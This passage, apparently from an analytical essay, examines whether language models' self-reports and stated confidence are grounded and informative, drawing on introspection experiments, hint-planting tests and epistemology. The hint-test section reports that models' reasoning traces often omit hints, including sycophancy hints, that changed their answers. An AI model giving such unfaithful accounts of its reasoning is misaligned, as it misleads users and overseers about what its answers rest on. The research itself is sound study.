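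Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, compared models from several companies without training them for the tasks. These included predicting a particular word of a reply before writing it, and working out which of five similar questions had produced a reply. Overall, models did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did ($p = 0.021$). But the comparison didn't adjust for similarity between models, so it can't answer Song's objection.

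In another of their tests, GPT-5.2 predicted which side of a moral dilemma it would take after reasoning at length, without doing the reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers were. The predictions may reflect self-knowledge, but the instruction to predict a considered decision might also have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully. The researchers found some support for the second explanation in Qwen3-32B, whose attention spread more widely over the text when it had to predict its decision.

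The outsider can be something other than a language model. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' hidden states. One experiment concerned conflicts between memory and context, such as when a model has learned that Paris is the capital of France but is told in its prompt that the capital is Rome. The model had to predict how strongly one of the two answers dominated in its hidden states, which comes close to reporting what an answer is based on.

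For the remembered answer, Llama 3 70B predicted the right one of three categories 46 per cent of the time, and Gemma 3 27B 48 per cent. A simple classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50 and 57 per cent. It had no access to later hidden states and no information that the prompt contained a conflict. The models' accuracy therefore doesn't show that they were reading their own states.

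In a related experiment, a probe defined the labels Llama had to predict. These labels reflected whether a sentence described something unethical, so a model could predict them by judging the sentence. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the probe's training labels, which removed the connection with ethics, Llama's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always giving the more common label. This is a severe test because the shuffled probe picks out an arbitrary property of the hidden states that a model may have no reason to track. A model that fails it may still be able to report states it normally uses.

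### Planting a hint

Researchers can also plant a reason in the question itself, which requires no access to the model's hidden states. They ask the question with and without a hint that favours a particular answer. If the answer changes to the one the hint suggests, they check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. In the best-known early example, a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, the correct option always came first in the sample questions.

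Later experiments apply the method to reasoning traces. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged its influence ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier tests found 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, though differences in method may explain some of the gap.

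The kind of hint also made a large difference. Models acknowledged only 35.5 per cent of hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9 per cent of sycophancy hints, which invite a model to agree with the user. A trace that doesn't mention a hint is therefore poor evidence that no hint influenced the answer.

A model's acknowledgment of a hint is evidence of grounding only if the model acknowledges hints less often when they have no effect. Suppose a hint changes the answer to 100 of 500 questions, and the model credits the hint in 80 of those cases, or 80 per cent. If it also credits the hint in 320 of the 400 cases where the hint changed nothing, the rate there is 80 per cent too, and its explanations can't be used to tell when the hint mattered. The model may just mention any hint it sees. The same weakness applies to what Nisbett and Wilson's students admitted about the word pairs.

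Even a changed answer doesn't prove that the hint changed it, because some models answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. Asking each question several times without the hint would show how often the answer changes anyway. A model's reasoning trace is also part of its input when it answers, so a hint can lead it to write a plausible argument, and the answer can then depend on both the hint and the argument. A trace that omits the hint is then incomplete, but the argument it gives may still be a real ground for the answer.

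### Grounded reports of false answers

None of these tests shows that grounded reports separate true answers from false ones. Injected concepts and preferences, such as Gregor Samsa's taste in washing machines, are neither true nor false. A model can correctly predict that it will name Chicago as Obama's birthplace, even though that answer is false. Hint tests do use questions with correct answers, but a model can truthfully report following a hint whether the hint was right or wrong.

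A grounded report may not help a user tell a recall-driven error from a correct answer, because "I recalled this from what I associate with his name" could be grounded in both cases. A model may also have grounds for a claim about one step of its processing but not the next. Lindsey mentions earlier research in which the mechanism that registers whether a model knows a person appeared to work separately from those that retrieve facts about that person. "I know who Obama is" could then be true and grounded even if the birthplace the model goes on to give is false. To find out whether grounded reports help users spot such errors, researchers would have to compare the reports given with correct answers to those given with recall-driven errors.

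## How much a report should change what one believes

Cheang and colleagues didn't ask their models for self-reports, so nobody knows how often LLaMA would claim to remember its recall-driven errors. But we can use their counts to calculate how much a user could learn from a perfectly accurate report of recall.

### The most that "I recall this" can tell a user

In Cheang and colleagues' test, LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 recall-driven errors and 7,381 unanchored errors. An answer picked at random therefore has a 28.5 per cent chance of being true. Now imagine that the model adds "I recall this" exactly when recall drives its answer, and assume for simplicity that it recalls every correct answer. The remark then accompanies all the correct answers, all the recall-driven errors and none of the unanchored ones:

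$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{3506}{3506 + 1406} = 0.714$$

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the remark appears with true answers divided by the rate at which it appears with false ones. It appears with every true answer and with 1,406 of the 8,787 false ones, or 16 per cent, so the ratio is $1/0.16$, or 6.25. The odds that an answer is true rise from about 2 to 5 before the report to about 5 to 2 after it.

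No report of recall can do better on these counts. Suppose the model makes the remark with probability $a$ when recall drives the answer and $b$ when it doesn't. Then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{3506\,a}{4912\,a + 7381\,b}$$

This is highest when $b = 0$, where $a$ cancels out and the value is 71.4 per cent. If the model always reports recall correctly but also claims it for 10 per cent of unanchored errors, the value falls to 62.1 per cent.

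The simplification makes the report seem more informative than it is. Some correct answers must fall below the researchers' dividing line, and a model that reported recall by the same standard wouldn't report recalling those. If half of the correct answers fell below the line, only 55 per cent of the answers with the remark would be true, compared with 19 per cent of those without it.

How much the report should change a user's belief also depends on the question. For the best-known people in the test, 52 per cent of the answers were correct and 14 per cent were recall-driven errors, so the perfect report would raise the chance that an answer is true from 52 to 79 per cent. For the least-known people it would raise the chance far more, from 5 to roughly 80 per cent, because the model seldom recalls anything about them.

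### Grounded reports and useful grounds

The imagined report is grounded, but it resembles a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast. The alarm correctly responds to smoke, but smoke doesn't always mean there is a fire.

Whether a ground separates truth from error depends on which errors the user is worried about. Recall, for example, separates correct answers from unanchored errors but not from recall-driven ones. The table assumes that the user is worried about recall-driven errors and that the model can also consult a register of births.

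| Did the ground produce the report? | Does the ground separate truth from error? | Example | What a user learns | A wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model consults the register, and this step leads it to write "I looked it up". | What the answer rests on, and that it is probably true | "It can't be wrong." The register may contain a mistake, or the model may have misread it. |
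| Yes | No | Recall produces both the answer and the words "I recall this". | That the answer is not a blind guess | "It really does recall this, so it must be true." |
| No | Yes | The model consults the register, but it writes "I looked it up" after every answer. | Nothing from the report, although the answer is probably true | "Its explanations have always come with right answers, so I can rely on them." It would write the same if the register were offline. |
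| No | No | Recall produces the answer, and the model writes "I looked it up" out of habit. | Nothing about this answer | "It names a source, so it must have checked." |

An ungrounded report can still correlate with correct answers. For example, a model might claim to recall a fact about a person whenever that person is famous, and its answers about famous people might be right more often. A user could learn something from such a claim, but only if they knew how often similar claims had accompanied correct answers.

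### What the standards say about the true answer

Suppose the model correctly outputs that Obama taught law in Chicago and adds "I remember this", as it does with the false birthplace. Suppose also, for now, that a model can have beliefs and reasons.

Pritchard's theory of factive reasons covers only perception. If we extended it to memory, the model's reason in the first case would be that it remembers Obama teaching law in Chicago. That reason would be sufficient, and the model can't have one like it for the birthplace. Williamson would call the first belief fully justified if it amounts to knowledge, which is doubtful because nearly 29 per cent of LLaMA's recalled answers (1,406 of 4,912) were false. Henry seems to lose his knowledge in a district full of fake barns for much the same reason.

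Internalists would say that the model has the same reason for a true answer as for a false one, namely that it seems to remember. Bartholain's thesis gives the two beliefs equal justification if the model can't tell its own states apart. The probes found a faint difference between correct answers and recall-driven errors, but the refusal experiment suggests that the model couldn't learn to use it much. Cohen and Comesaña could call both beliefs rational. On any of these views, "I remember this" gives the true answer no more support than the false one.

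The error rate may also be a defeater. The factory worker's lamp was on one day in ten, whereas more than one in four recalled answers is wrong. On the accounts of Pollock, Simion, and Graham and Lyons, someone who knows this rate but can't tell which answers are wrong has less justification for believing even the true ones. Pritchard's theory would no longer apply, since he restricts it to subjects with no reason for doubt. Lasonen-Aarnio might still call the belief justified but the believer unreasonable for ignoring the rate. Reliabilism doesn't set a threshold, so a reliabilist has to decide whether a process that is right 71 per cent of the time is reliable enough.

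Any of these verdicts could concern the model or the user, and the verdict for one can differ from the verdict for the other. Someone who has read Cheang and colleagues' paper knows the error rate, while the model may have no information about it. Even if the model has a factive reason, the user may not. For example, if Henry phones a friend who knows about the fakes and says "I see a barn", all she has to go on is a remark he would also have made in front of a fake.

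### Can the model be the one who is justified?

If the question is about the model's own justification, there has to be a subject who has it. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova raises three objections to the view that language models introspect. She targets a "lightweight" account, on which a system introspects if it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use this information to control its behaviour. She intends each objection to work even if the one before it fails.

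She argues first that introspection takes time, so the same subject has to exist throughout, and that language models have no such subject. A conversation with a chatbot is a series of separate computations, perhaps in different data centres, connected by a transcript that the software feeds back in at every turn. The transcript may read as if someone were examining her own mind, but a fictional character's diary can read that way too.

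Zakharova anticipates the reply that a subject might exist just long enough to introspect, during a single pass through the model. One could also reply that text isn't the only connection between earlier and later steps, since Gemma's stated confidence seemed to draw on a hidden state from the end of its answer. But this internal link falls well short of the lasting memories, beliefs and desires she has in mind.

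Her second objection concerns a kind of mistake that introspection seems to exclude. A person who feels hungry may be wrong about what she feels, but she can't sensibly wonder whether someone else is feeling it instead. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Zakharova argues that models lack it because their self-reports rest on public text. In an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan, a model wrote a passage and then estimated its own "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are. It could have made the same estimate from another model's passage. Similarly, a person who rereads her own muddled paragraph and concludes that she must have been anxious is making an inference that any reader could make.

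This is a good objection to the temperature experiment, but other experiments avoid it. Lindsey injected concepts that appeared nowhere in the text. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report facts about their own processing that a reader couldn't see. In some models, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Geiping asked such models which expert a particular layer had ranked highest for a particular word. With 256 experts, a guess would almost always be wrong, and a researcher with access to the model can check the answer. He reports that models can learn to answer such questions without losing other abilities.

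Geiping compares this ability to proprioception, the sense by which people know where their limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection. His results show that a model's reports needn't rest on public text, but not that models have this access without special training or can report their reasons for an answer. Lindsey's own results also give Zakharova some support, because the model tended to report a planted word as its own when he had planted the matching concept too. This isn't quite the error she describes, since the concept was inside the model, but the report was wrong about who had put it there.

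Zakharova's third objection is that the lightweight account makes introspection too common. The thermostats in a smart heating system monitor every room, adjust to one another and send messages to the owner's phone, yet nobody thinks the system introspects. Defenders can reply that thermostats have no mental states to monitor. She answers that the account doesn't require a system to represent its states as mental, so the same mechanism would count as introspection in one system and as mere regulation in another.

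Singh and colleagues have a similar worry. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some quantity passed a threshold. Even if it were always right, they wouldn't say it was monitoring itself. They compare real self-monitoring to a computer program that can get a description of the values in its memory as well as use them. Defenders of the lightweight account may accept that some forms of introspection are this simple, but Zakharova would say that calling something introspection then explains very little.

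If her objections succeed, the model has no justified or unjustified beliefs about itself, and the standards apply only to the user. The calculation still works even if no one inside the model remembers anything, because it requires only that the words "I recall this" depend on recall, as the thermostat's message depends on the temperature.

### A witness or an instrument

A user might rely on the model as she would on a witness. Most philosophers think that testimony requires an intention to communicate, which present models probably lack. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes treating AI systems as if they were human witnesses, without attributing mental states to them. This comparison supports a conclusion about the machine only if the features that matter in the human case have counterparts in the machine and no known difference between the two undermines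 the inference. For instance, someone choosing between two human experts should consider their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree, and the same considerations apply to choosing between two AI systems.

Bell thinks the comparison is less likely to work when a question depends on the system's internal structure, and he lists sincerity among the human traits that AI systems lack. "I remember this" seems to be such a case. When a human witness says it, listeners assume that she is sincere and would have noticed if she were only guessing. Neither assumption is safe with a model, so a user who takes the remark as she would from a person will probably give it too much weight. It is safer to treat the remark like an instrument reading and check how often the model makes it when its answer is false.

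Bell also discusses Amber Ross's proposed conditions for deferring to a system whose workings nobody can follow. One is that no transparent system can practically do the same task. An encyclopedia can tell a user where Obama was born, and she can see where its information comes from. So on a natural reading of Ross's condition, she shouldn't simply defer to the model on this question, however good its explanation is.

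### Does a track record make the report redundant?

A user who needs to know error rates anyway might ignore the model's reports about itself and go by its past results. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for doing so in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer exam-style questions correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6 per cent of the time and Qwen's 78.2 per cent, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own success.

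They also trained a much smaller model on the past results of eight models to estimate the chance that a given answer to a question was right. For answers from Gemma 3 27B, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.738 for Gemma's stated confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.890 and 0.805.

These results show that a good record can beat a model's stated confidence, but not that the confidence is redundant. A report is redundant only if it makes no difference once the record is known:

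$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{record}, \text{report}) = P(\text{true} \mid \text{record})$$

A weaker signal can still add information to a stronger one. For example, judging by LLaMA's record on the best-known people, an answer about one of them has a 52 per cent chance of being true, and the imagined report of recall would raise this to 79 per cent.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether real models have private information to report by training probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the model's own hidden states, and others used those of a different model reading the same question. Over all questions, the model's own states gave no consistent advantage. But the two models were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of factual questions, so a probe using the other model's states could do well by detecting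 whether that model would succeed. On questions that only one model answered correctly, the model's own states predicted its success about 5 per cent better for factual questions, but still gave no advantage in mathematics.

These models seem to hold some private information about whether they will get a fact right. The advantage is small, and it appeared in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The evidence comes from a probe rather than from asking the models, and a spoken report could easily lose a signal this weak.

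Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, warns against relying on a model's past success alone, because the model may fail on problems unlike those in its track record. Xiao and colleagues' predictor likewise generalized less well to new sets of questions than to new models. A grounded report might help on new questions, since recall may work the same way on a new topic. But the user would need further tests to have reason to think the report is still grounded there.

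### Checks from outside

Cheang and colleagues recommend combining models with outside fact-checking or retrieval. Suppose a reference work confirms 99 per cent of true answers and, through mistakes of its own, 2 per cent of false ones, which gives a confirmation a likelihood ratio of 49.5. If it confirms an answer that the model has accurately reported recalling, the chance that the answer is true rises from 71.4 to over 99 per cent. If the model reports looking something up, a user can also open the source and check whether it contains the reported information. A log of the model's searches would show whether the model consulted that source.

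A second model is quicker to consult but may share the first one's mistakes. Suppose it repeats 80 per cent of the first model's true answers. If it also repeats 40 per cent of the recall-driven errors, its agreement raises the chance that an answer is true from 71 to only 83 per cent. If it repeats just 5 per cent of them, the chance rises to almost 98 per cent. These rates are invented, but Ashuach and colleagues found that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which is a reason to expect some shared errors. For example, two models trained on many of the same texts about Obama may both have learned to associate him with Chicago.

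Domain constraints are facts about a subject that any correct answer has to fit. Rathkopf describes their use in AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules. Its training penalises structures in which atoms overlap or chemical bonds have impossible lengths. The evidence for these constraints comes largely from outside the training data, so they can expose errors that the data would not. AlphaFold also gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score, and scientists have reason to use these scores because later experiments have tended to confirm the parts that scored high.

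Constraints on facts about people are much looser. A father can't be younger than his child, and nobody can marry before being born, so a program could reject some wrong answers about parents, spouses and birth dates. But no such constraint rules out Chicago as Obama's birthplace, because it is a real city in the right country and existed when he was born. A user who wants to know whether he was born there still has to look it up.
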